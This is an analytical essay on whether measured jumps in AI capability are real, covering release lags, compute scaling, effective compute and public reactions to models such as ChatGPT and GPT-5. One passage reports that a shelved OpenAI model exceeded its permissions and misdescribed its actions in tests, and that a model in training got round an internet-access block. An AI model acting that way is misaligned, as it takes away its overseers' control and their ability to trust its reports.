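Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the share after each. The share peaked at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. To test for a break, he kept a running total of how far each value was above or below the average, then compared its largest excursion with the largest excursions in 10,000 random reorderings of the values. The test placed a change in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004.

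Krakauer acknowledges that the test confuses a trend over time with a change in structure, which weakens that result considerably. Neighbouring values in the sequence share all but one of their models, so they are bound to be similar. Shuffling destroys that similarity, so an ordinary slow drift can look like a significant break.

The later drop to 64% is no more reliable, because it rests on four models and four tests. A stricter check against randomly scrambled scores found no reliable second factor in any group of models large enough to test, so Krakauer treats the evidence for one as suggestive. Much of the agreement between tests also comes from newer models being better at everything. When he removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five tests, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

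Hinge fits also place the acceleration in the ECI close to early 2024. However, the two analyses depend on many of the same models, and Krakauer took some of his scores from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent analyses would be.

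## How much of a jump is made by the timing of releases?

Pooling many tests smooths the record, but each score is still dated by the model's release. Epoch AI's table gives a release date for each version of each model, and *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* treats those dates as certain in its calculations. The release dates are exact, but they are later than the dates when the models reached their capabilities, because companies spend months training and testing a model before releasing it. The release lag is the time between a model reaching its capability inside a company and its public release.

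Capability also builds up gradually during training. Developers save copies of a model as training goes on, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can test each one, so they see a series of rising scores where a public chart shows a single point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that nearly all of its published results come from the final snapshot, although early signs during training had already suggested that the model would be very capable. OpenAI also compared GPT-4's checkpoints, using automated tests for harmful answers.

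### A steady company with one late release

If capability grows at a constant pace, the rise from one release to the next is

> rise = pace × (time between releases − increase in the lag)

A constant release lag moves the whole record later without changing the size of any step. At a trend of 14 points a year, each month the lag shortens adds about 1.2 points to the next step, and each month it lengthens removes the same amount.

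Suppose a company improves at exactly that pace and finishes a new model every two months. In one scenario, it releases each model immediately. In two others, it holds back the model from month 4 for nine months, releases nothing else in the meantime, and then releases either that model or its newest one.

| Month | Newest finished model | Record, no delay | Record, old model released in month 13 | Record, newest model released in month 13 |
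|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 102.3 | 102.3 | 102.3 | 102.3 |
| 4 | 104.7 | 104.7 | 102.3 | 102.3 |
| 6 | 107.0 | 107.0 | 102.3 | 102.3 |
| 8 | 109.3 | 109.3 | 102.3 | 102.3 |
| 10 | 111.7 | 111.7 | 102.3 | 102.3 |
| 12 | 114.0 | 114.0 | 102.3 | 102.3 |
| 13 | 114.0 | 114.0 | 104.7 | 114.0 |
| 14 | 116.3 | 116.3 | 116.3 | 116.3 |
| 16 | 118.7 | 118.7 | 118.7 | 118.7 |

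Without the delay, no step is larger than 2.3 points. With it, the public sees no gain for eleven months and then a step of 11.7 points, in month 13 or 14. Someone who measured only from month 12 to month 16 would find a pace of 49 points a year, three and a half times the true pace.

The AI Impacts formula works for one of the delayed versions. When the company releases its newest model, the formula subtracts the eleven-month wait and gives no discontinuity. When the company releases the old model first, the wait before the next release is only one month, so the month 14 model appears to be nine months ahead of trend, which is exactly the length of the delay.

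### How long companies held their models

Companies have published enough to date some of the steps between training and release.

| Model | Earliest date inside the company | Announcement | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| o3 | Not published | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025, as a different model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in wide internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None (partners only) |

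GPT-4's release lag was about seven months. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in August 2022 to look for dangerous behaviour, and was still running its own adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. OpenAI's *GPT‑4* (2023) reports that the company spent six months making the model safer.

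OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the model's exam results mainly to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained model did as well on average as the version trained further on human feedback. GPT-4 therefore probably had much of the capability that the ECI measures by the end of August 2022. Later training did make its answers more factual, and outside testers had found the model hard to use before that training.

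The o3 dates are harder to interpret because the released o3 was not the model that ARC Prize had tested, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company finished either one. According to VentureBeat, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the announcement that selected safety researchers would get the models first, and that o3-mini would follow by the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January, 42 days after announcing it. The release of o3 came 117 days after the announcement.

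Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It announced the model 42 days after that internal launch. It released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, 105 days after the internal launch.

### Moving the jumps to earlier dates

In Epoch's extended index, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points more than GPT-3.5 and came out 364 days later. Epoch measured a trend of 8.3 points a year for the period, which puts GPT-4 about seven weeks behind the trend. If GPT-4 is instead dated to the end of August 2022, the gap shortens to 169 days and GPT-4 is about five months ahead of the trend. The plateau after it lengthens from 352 days to 547.

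This calculation moves GPT-4 but leaves GPT-3.5 at its release date. OpenAI must also have finished GPT-3.5 before releasing it, and if that lag was also about seven months, the two corrections cancel. Redating can therefore make GPT-4 at most five months early.

Redating also enlarges the jump of late 2024. OpenAI published scores for o1 on 12 September, three months before it released the full model. The September version was probably about as good as the released one, because OpenAI's GPQA Diamond score of 77.3% is close to the 76–77% that Epoch later measured. If o1 is dated to September, the steps at o1-mini and o1 merge into one of 12.7 points, followed by 200 days without a new record.

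On ARC-AGI-1, the jump is about a third smaller and comes four months later when scores are dated by model release instead of announcement. By announcement date, the best language model score rose from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7% in December 2024, at the cheaper of the two settings. By release date, it reached 53% in April 2025.

Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's earlier trend grows from 5.8 points to 7.4 if the model is dated to its internal use on 24 February instead of its release. Anthropic's slope ratio changes far more. With the break at Opus 4.6, the time between the two models falls from 61 days to 19, and the ratio rises from 4.28 to about 14. If Opus 4.6 had also been in internal use for six weeks before its release, dating both models to internal use would return the ratio to 4.28.

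### Could shorter lags explain the acceleration?

Release lags seem to have shortened, which would make progress look faster than it was. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck notes that OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, whereas Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview about a month after deploying it internally. He attributes the change to competition.

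Release timing has little effect on the long-run pace. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are 1,120 days apart by public dates and 1,273 days apart by the internal dates in the table, so public dates overstate the pace by up to 14%. The true figure is probably lower. GPT-4's internal date is the end of training, while Mythos Preview's is when staff started using it, and Anthropic must have finished much of its training before then.

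In Epoch's hinge fit, the record rose 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If internal progress was steady, the 20 months of releases up to December 2025 would have had to contain 37 months of progress, so the lag between internal progress and release would have had to shrink by 17 months. The longest lag documented for a record-setting model is about seven months.

Timing is also a poor explanation for the step of September 2024. To produce a gap of 4.7 points, the lag before release would have had to shorten suddenly by four months at the 14.2 points a year of Epoch's line for reasoning models, or by nine months at the 6.4 points a year of its line for models without reasoning. Buck thinks OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, because rumours of a project called Q* date from November 2023. Those rumours may only show when the method existed, since nothing public shows how capable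 the system was then. In any case, a long delay would have made o1 less impressive relative to the public trend, unless the delays for earlier models were even longer.

### Shelved, paused and restricted models

In 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model exceeded its permissions and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that days earlier, after a model in training had got round a block on internet access, OpenAI had also stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until it had further precautions in place.

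The two decisions look the same on a public chart, because OpenAI releases nothing in either case, but their later effects should differ. If a company shelves a release for three months but keeps improving its models at 14 points a year, the missing 3.5 points appear in the next release. If it stops training for three months, that gain is postponed, and no hidden progress builds up to produce a step. The difference is less clear in practice, since researchers can keep developing methods while the large training runs are stopped.

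Restricted release creates a different problem, because the public may be able to test a model on some subjects but not others. Anthropic released its June model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for only a small number of trusted partners. *Behold Mythos!* describes the two as identical except that Fable 5 won't answer prompts on subjects such as security, biology and chemistry. A mathematics record can use Fable 5's score without much loss, but a record of hacking ability that includes only public models will miss what the same system can do without the safeguards.

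Counting restricted models also changes the size of the steps credited to other companies. Mythos Preview's estimated ECI is between 158.6 and 161, and the record when it was announced was 158.6. If Mythos Preview had counted toward the record, GPT-5.5 Pro's rise 16 days later could have been as small as 0.7 points instead of 3.2.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

Buck's median guess is that working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. The estimate covers everything useful for AI safety, including how companies train their models, so it is only a rough guide to the gap in scores. If the capability gap is also about 2.5 months, internal models are about 3 points ahead on the ECI.

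Particular models can be much further ahead. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, cite an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition months before the company planned to release it. They expect the gap to widen, since a company whose models speed up its own research has a reason not to sell them to competitors. Buck also thinks a company with a secure lead might release more slowly. Even a constant lag would hide more if progress sped up. At twice the present pace, a 2.5-month lag would hide about 6 points.

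The best evidence would be a company's dated scores for successive checkpoints on one fixed set of tests, including checkpoints of models it never released. Each training run starts with a weak model, so the series to compare with the public record is the best score among all the company's models on each date. If that series rose steadily while the public record stayed flat and then jumped, the timing of releases caused the jump. A sharp rise in the internal series would mean that the company had made a sudden advance. METR has seen scores of this kind from Anthropic, but too few are public to make the comparison.

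Dated predictions would also help. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its HumanEval results based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI said it hoped to register predictions for more abilities before future training runs. Buck mentions a more recent source, a California law that requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but these reports need not contain benchmark scores.

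### When several companies release at once

Competitors' releases can also hide one company's jump in the industry record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than Anthropic's October 2024 model but set no industry record, because o1 had already scored 0.9 points higher. Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's previous general release, by 6.6 points in 54 days. It raised the industry record by only 0.8 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro had come out between the two.

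Suppose three equally good companies each release a model every six months, with their releases staggered two months apart, and all improve at 14 points a year. Each company's own record rises 7 points at a time, while the combined record rises 2.3 points every two months. If one company then holds back a model for nine months, the combined record has two gaps of four months, each followed by a step of 4.7 points. In the earlier example, the same delay produced a step of 11.7 points in a single company's record.

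The Decoder reports that the steps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent since GPT-4's year at the top. In 2023 no rival was close enough to set a new record when OpenAI went a long time between releases. AI companies are still less evenly matched than the three in the example, and OpenAI's schedule still shapes the record because most of the record-setting models are its own. But when OpenAI shelved its October release, no long plateau followed, because Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record by mid-November.

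## Does a jump over time remain a jump when measured against compute?

Even without a delay, a company can produce a step in the record by training its next model with far more compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) than its last. If one release uses ten times as much compute as the one before, scores jump when plotted against date, but the same scores may lie on a smooth curve when plotted against compute.

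### A step in time on a smooth curve

During training, a language model learns to predict text, and its prediction error falls as a power of training compute, *F*:

> error = A × F^(−β)

*A* and β are constants. If β is 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 21%, however large the model already is. Ability on an index like the ECI behaves in a similar way. Ho and colleagues assume that it rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor:

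> ability = c + k × ln(F)

Here *k* measures how much compute helps, and *c* is the quality of the training method. The score on a single test follows the usual S-shaped curve as ability increases.

In the example below, each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points of ability. The test has a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.2. The developer normally multiplies its compute by about 3.2 a year, but by ten in year 3.

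| Year | Compute (year 0 = 1) | Error (year 0 = 1) | Ability | Ability on the old trend over time | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 120.0 | 120.0 | 12% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 124.5 | 124.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.79 | 129.0 | 129.0 | 45% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.63 | 138.0 | 133.5 | 83% |
| 4 | 316 | 0.56 | 142.5 | 138.0 | 92% |

Plotted over time, the scores show a step change of 4.5 points, or a full year of progress, and every later model keeps that gain. Plotted against compute, all five models lie exactly on one line. If the developer had instead reached 138 in year 3 through a better training method, with its usual increase in compute, the chart over time would look identical, but the chart against compute would show a step.

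### How well compute has predicted scores

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described how the error in predicting text fell along a power law over several orders of magnitude of compute, with only tiny deviations, while scores on particular tasks could stay flat and then rise sharply. The team compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

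In three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. An S-curve through the last two scores predicts about 3% at 6 billion parameters, so the rise was somewhat sharper than a single S-curve. Cases like this, familiar from the debate about emergent abilities, show that a jump on one test can remain a jump when measured against compute instead of time, even when the models differ only in size.

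Later work mostly agreed that broad scores are easier to forecast. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that benchmark performance is moderately predictable from compute. They add that forecasts are especially hard before scores on a test begin to rise steeply. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reached a similar view and warned that scaling laws are observed patterns that may not hold forever.

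In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto predicted emergent abilities from models' results on other benchmarks rather than directly from compute. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that compute predicts these abilities than a successful prediction from compute itself would be.

Scores on individual tests are loosely related to compute. Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ operations, and MATH Level 5 scores by about 17. The MATH trend was much noisier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% using about a fifth as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 45%.

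### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

To measure *k*, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training method stays the same and the size varies. A tenfold increase in compute added an average of about 0.39 units on their scale, or roughly 9 ECI points, and the three families ranged from about 6 to 10 points. The ECI scores themselves suggest a wider range, from about 15 points per tenfold increase for Llama 2 to only 5 between the two largest Llama 3.1 models.

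| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | About 3 × 10²³ | None |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Probably under 1.2 times GPT-4o's | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | 150.0 |

These are outside estimates, and some are rough. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. At the average slope, that fivefold range corresponds to 6 to 7 ECI points, more than the step of September 2024. Epoch's range for GPT-4o is just as wide.

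GPT-3 has no ECI score, but METR has estimated time horizons for both GPT-3 and GPT-4. The horizon grew 36-fold between them, while compute grew about 70-fold. Compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, which would be a 95-fold increase over the 34 months between the two models. GPT-4's compute was therefore roughly in line with the trend, and much of the leap from GPT-3 looks like the result of almost three years of ordinary compute growth appearing in a single release.

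GPT-4.5 is the clearest test of scaling up pre-training, because OpenAI gave it about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and no long reasoning. The average slope predicts a gain of 9 points, and the actual gain was 11.4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, compares GPT-4.5 with the trend across the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. GPT-4.5 was on or above that trend.

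The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves only two or three points to be explained by two years of better training methods. Other companies had gained more than that from better methods. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 129.1 in September 2024 with a little over a third of GPT-4's compute. Either a tenfold increase in compute adds less than 9 points at this scale, or GPT-4.5 benefited little from those advances.

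GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of multiplying compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next step on that path at about 10²⁷ operations, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 still scored 12.4 points higher, so on a plot of score against compute, a line joining OpenAI's flagship models in order of release turns back toward lower compute.

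### The reasoning models jump here too

o1 stands out even more on a chart against compute than on a chart against time. It scored 13.3 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, its likely starting point. A 20% increase in compute should add less than one point.

Epoch expresses such gains as a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra pre-training compute that would have produced the same score without the new method. For GPT-4o and o1, the calculation goes like this:

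1. Fit an S-curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models on one benchmark.
2. Find the point on the curve that matches o1's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide by the compute used for GPT-4o.

The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10, across three mathematics and science tests and for both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models. On these tests, reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, the network design that modern language models use.

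The answer depends heavily on the curve used to convert scores to compute. o1 beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. Epoch found a trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute across many companies' models, and at that rate the gap would take more than 200 times the compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, which combines many benchmarks, o1's lead over GPT-4o is 0.51 units. That is equivalent to about 21 times the compute with the average *k*, 13 times with the highest and 70 times with the lowest.

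Epoch warns that its method may underestimate the extra compute needed to reach o1's score. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve attributes some gains to compute that came from elsewhere. This makes the curve steeper and lowers the estimate. The size of a jump also depends on the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. All the estimates have central values well above the extra compute that OpenAI actually used, so the jump remains when measured against compute, but its size is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

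### Counting more kinds of compute

Total training compute already includes reinforcement learning, so its omission can't explain the jump at o1. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, and it used too little compute to move o1 far along the axis. Before late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Other compute missing from the axis might still explain the jump.

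Epoch illustrates the effect with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth as much, so a chart of performance against total compute would show a jump.

Plotting scores against reinforcement-learning compute alone gives a smoother picture. In OpenAI's chart for o1, accuracy climbed steadily as that compute grew. But the curve describes a single method, and earlier models, which used almost no reinforcement-learning compute, have no obvious place on it. This compute also can't be treated separately for long. Epoch cites an estimate that companies could scale it tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training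 compute after eight months, and any further growth would require a much larger total budget.

Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, is harder to add. Training happens once and inference recurs with every question, so there is no natural way to convert one into the other. The same model can also appear at many points on the axis, depending on how much it writes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Counting those tokens would account for part of the reasoning models' lead, but the roughly half of the gain that Epoch attributes to training would remain.

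The final training run is also only part of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If all of this compute is counted, GPT-5 probably used more than GPT-4.5 and would no longer sit behind it on the compute axis. But the increase was less than twofold, which can explain only a small part of a 12-point gain. It is also unclear which compute to count. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller model's total.

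### Effective compute

Another repair is to multiply compute by the gains from better methods. If a new method reaches a given score with a tenth of the compute, each operation counts as ten. The product is called effective compute, and in Ho and colleagues' model it works out as

> effective compute = F × e^((c − c₀) ÷ k)

where c₀ is the quality of some older method. Substituting this into the formula for ability gives

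> ability = c₀ + k × ln(effective compute)

Every model now lies exactly on one line, however suddenly it arrived, because *c* is whatever part of its ability compute doesn't explain. A new method that doubled every score overnight would appear as a large increase in effective compute, and the curve would stay smooth. Effective compute calculated from benchmark scores therefore can't show that those scores didn't jump.

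An estimate of method gains from other evidence avoids the problem, but the published figures differ a great deal.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability |
|---|---|
| Ho's earlier study, 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on compute and date | About 20-fold (7 to 40) |
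| MIRI, models of 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The first and last figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its figure is for catch-up, meaning how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached, so it may not apply to the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all between 3-fold and 4-fold a year.

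The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows how much it matters whether progress is measured against time or compute. The models came out 2.4 years apart and differ by 1.05 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. At the average *k*, a gap of that size requires about 520 times more effective compute.

- If methods improve sixfold a year, they supply a factor of about 74, and GPT-5 needs about seven times GPT-4's compute. That is plausible for a model that used less than GPT-4.5.
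- If methods improve threefold a year, they supply a factor of about 14, and GPT-5 needs 37 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 had only ten times.

At the sixfold rate, GPT-5 looks unremarkable, but Ho and colleagues derived that rate from the scores of models released in the same years. The threefold rate comes from an earlier period, so it is closer to a prediction, and at that rate GPT-5 is well above the line. The shortfall is at least a factor of 3.7, which a tenfold gain from reasoning training would more than cover. This suggests that the reasoning method was a break from the earlier rate of improvement. The evidence is not strong, because the highest value of *k* reduces the shortfall to about 1.4.

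Some compute figures are themselves inferred from benchmark scores, so using them to show that scores follow compute would also be circular. One example is Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch labels low-precision.

Comparisons over short periods can also give very wrong rates of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless calculation would make this a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold. But OpenAI presumably had much of its method months before GPT-5's release.

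A fairer test would fix the estimate of method gains before the next model appears, then check whether the model's score matches the prediction from its compute and that estimate. Developers can also separate the effects of compute and methods by training models with the old and new methods at several sizes. Ho and colleagues couldn't do this with public data, and they had too few models to tell whether better methods help more at larger scale, which would change *k* as well as *c*.

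### Which axis for which question

Calendar time is the right axis for preparation and policy. A regulator, a school or a company's security team has to deal with a new ability when it arrives, whether it came from a larger training run or a better-designed one. Knowing that a large run is coming may give some warning, but the time available to respond is still measured in months.

Compute is a better axis than time for testing whether a method has a threshold. If an ability appears only above a certain scale, training models the same way at several sizes will reveal it, whereas successive releases often differ in both size and method. Google DeepMind also defines continuity relative to inputs such as compute, so a jump over time caused by a sudden increase in spending needn't count as discontinuous progress.

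Training compute and benchmark scores do not always jump together. GPT-4.5 used much more training compute, but its scores stayed near the expected curve. o1 scored much higher with almost no increase in training compute, so a law that applied only above a fixed amount of training compute would have treated it much like GPT-4o.

### The closed models of 2026

This analysis can't be repeated for the leading models of 2026 because their developers haven't published their training compute. Epoch AI has far less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, than for open ones, and its chart of benchmark scores against compute omits even o1.

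If Claude Mythos Preview's fivefold higher price reflected five times as much training compute, the average slope would predict a gain of about 6 ECI points. Its lead of 5.8 points over Anthropic's earlier trend equals roughly 4.6 points on the ECI scale, so a larger training run could account for the whole step without any new method. But price is a poor guide to training compute, since it also reflects the cost of running the model and the company's margin. METR has seen Anthropic's compute figures, but other outsiders can't check them or place Mythos Preview on the curve.

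GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem. In September 2025 Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The model came out a year later, about six weeks ahead of the ECI trend. Without knowing its training compute, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that small lead came from a much larger run with modest returns or from better methods at about the same scale.

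## Why do the jumps people notice differ from the measured ones?

ChatGPT drew a far larger public reaction than any earlier language model when OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, but it did not set a benchmark record. In Epoch's extended index, the record stayed at GPT-3.5's 118.6 from March 2022 until GPT-4 came out a year later. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 tuned for conversation, and the underlying model had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022).

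### ChatGPT and the models already on sale

Developers could already pay to use several related models through OpenAI's programming interface. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) collected scores for three of them and for gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI later sold to developers. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult language and logic tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
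|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 55.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | – |
| code-davinci-002 | 66.6% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 47.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 64.6% | 70.7% | – |
| **gpt-3.5-turbo** | 74.9% | 67.3% | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 86.4% | – | 67.0% |

gpt-3.5-turbo's only sizeable gain over the older models is 8 points on GSM8K, and it scored lower than two of them on BIG-Bench Hard. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the scores come from several teams that prompted the models differently. For example, OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3.5 on MMLU is 70.0%, almost 3 points higher than the one in the table. GPT-4's lead of 17 to 19 points over gpt-3.5-turbo is much too large to be explained by differences in prompting.

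Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in a broader comparison, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. They ran six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks, and gpt-3.5-turbo did about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year and that the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had become so popular.

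With ChatGPT, people could now use a model for free in a web page, correct it and ask follow-up questions. OpenAI had also trained it for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to steer the model towards the kinds of answers the trainers ranked highly. It had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, which it never marketed to the public.

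Two OpenAI releases in 2022 were close to an experiment on how a model's packaging affects the attention it gets. VentureBeat (2022) reports that OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 on the Monday of the week it released ChatGPT. Like ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 was trained on human preferences, and it scored about as well, but OpenAI offered it to developers rather than to the public.

Fortune (2023) reports that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had 100 million monthly users in January, with about 13 million visitors a day, more than double the December level (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) puts the total at 123 million and reports that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years.

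Later usage didn't follow the benchmark record either. Fortune (2023) reported that visits to ChatGPT's website fell 9.7% in June, three months after GPT-4 came out. By 6 November, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), although no model had beaten GPT-4's score since March.

### GPT-5 and the models in between

GPT-5 had almost the opposite reception. OpenAI gave every ChatGPT user access to the model on 7 August 2025 and called it "a significant leap in intelligence" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Many users and commentators were disappointed, and some took the release as a sign that progress was slowing.

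Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using a method it calls naive. For each period, it chose benchmarks that people in AI cited widely, especially ones on which the older model had struggled, and subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's. It needed different tests for the second comparison because the old ones had saturated. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval.

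Epoch found large gains in both periods, partly because of its method, since any test on which the old model did badly leaves the new one plenty of room to improve. Epoch acknowledges that such comparisons are subjective and that raw percentage points are an imperfect measure. For three tests, it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions. One was the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, a much better model, so the measured gain on that test is probably too small.

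METR's time horizons are a better basis for comparison because the measure is the same for all three models. The horizon grew 36-fold in the about 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the about 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so it doubled roughly every six months in both periods.

The difference was how much of the second gain people had already seen. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the table shows its lead over earlier OpenAI models.

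| Last OpenAI model used | Release | ECI | Gain on moving to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 brought well over a year of progress to someone who had used only GPT-4o, but less than three months to a subscriber who already used o3. OpenAI's heaviest users, who were also the most likely to write about the release, had therefore already seen nearly 90% of the gain. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would have looked like an enormous jump.

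Even people coming from GPT-4o may not have seen the whole difference. GPT-5 in ChatGPT chose between a quick answer and longer reasoning, and its ECI score presumably reflects the longer reasoning. The table has no separate score for GPT-5's quick answers, but the gap can be large in later models. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, designed for quick answers, scores 143.6. That 15-point gap equals about a year of progress at the recent pace.

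### DeepSeek-R1 and Mythos Preview

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 had an ECI of 139.7, which was 3 points below o1, a model already on sale, and put it a little over two months behind Epoch's trend line. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day as investors questioned how much computing power AI would need.

R1's price and origin explain the reaction better than its score does. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and anyone could download the model. Investors had expected American companies to keep a larger lead. The ECI measures none of this, but R1 does stand out among downloadable models. It scored 6.6 points more than the previous best, DeepSeek-V3, which was less than four weeks old. That gain was as large as o1-mini's in the overall record.

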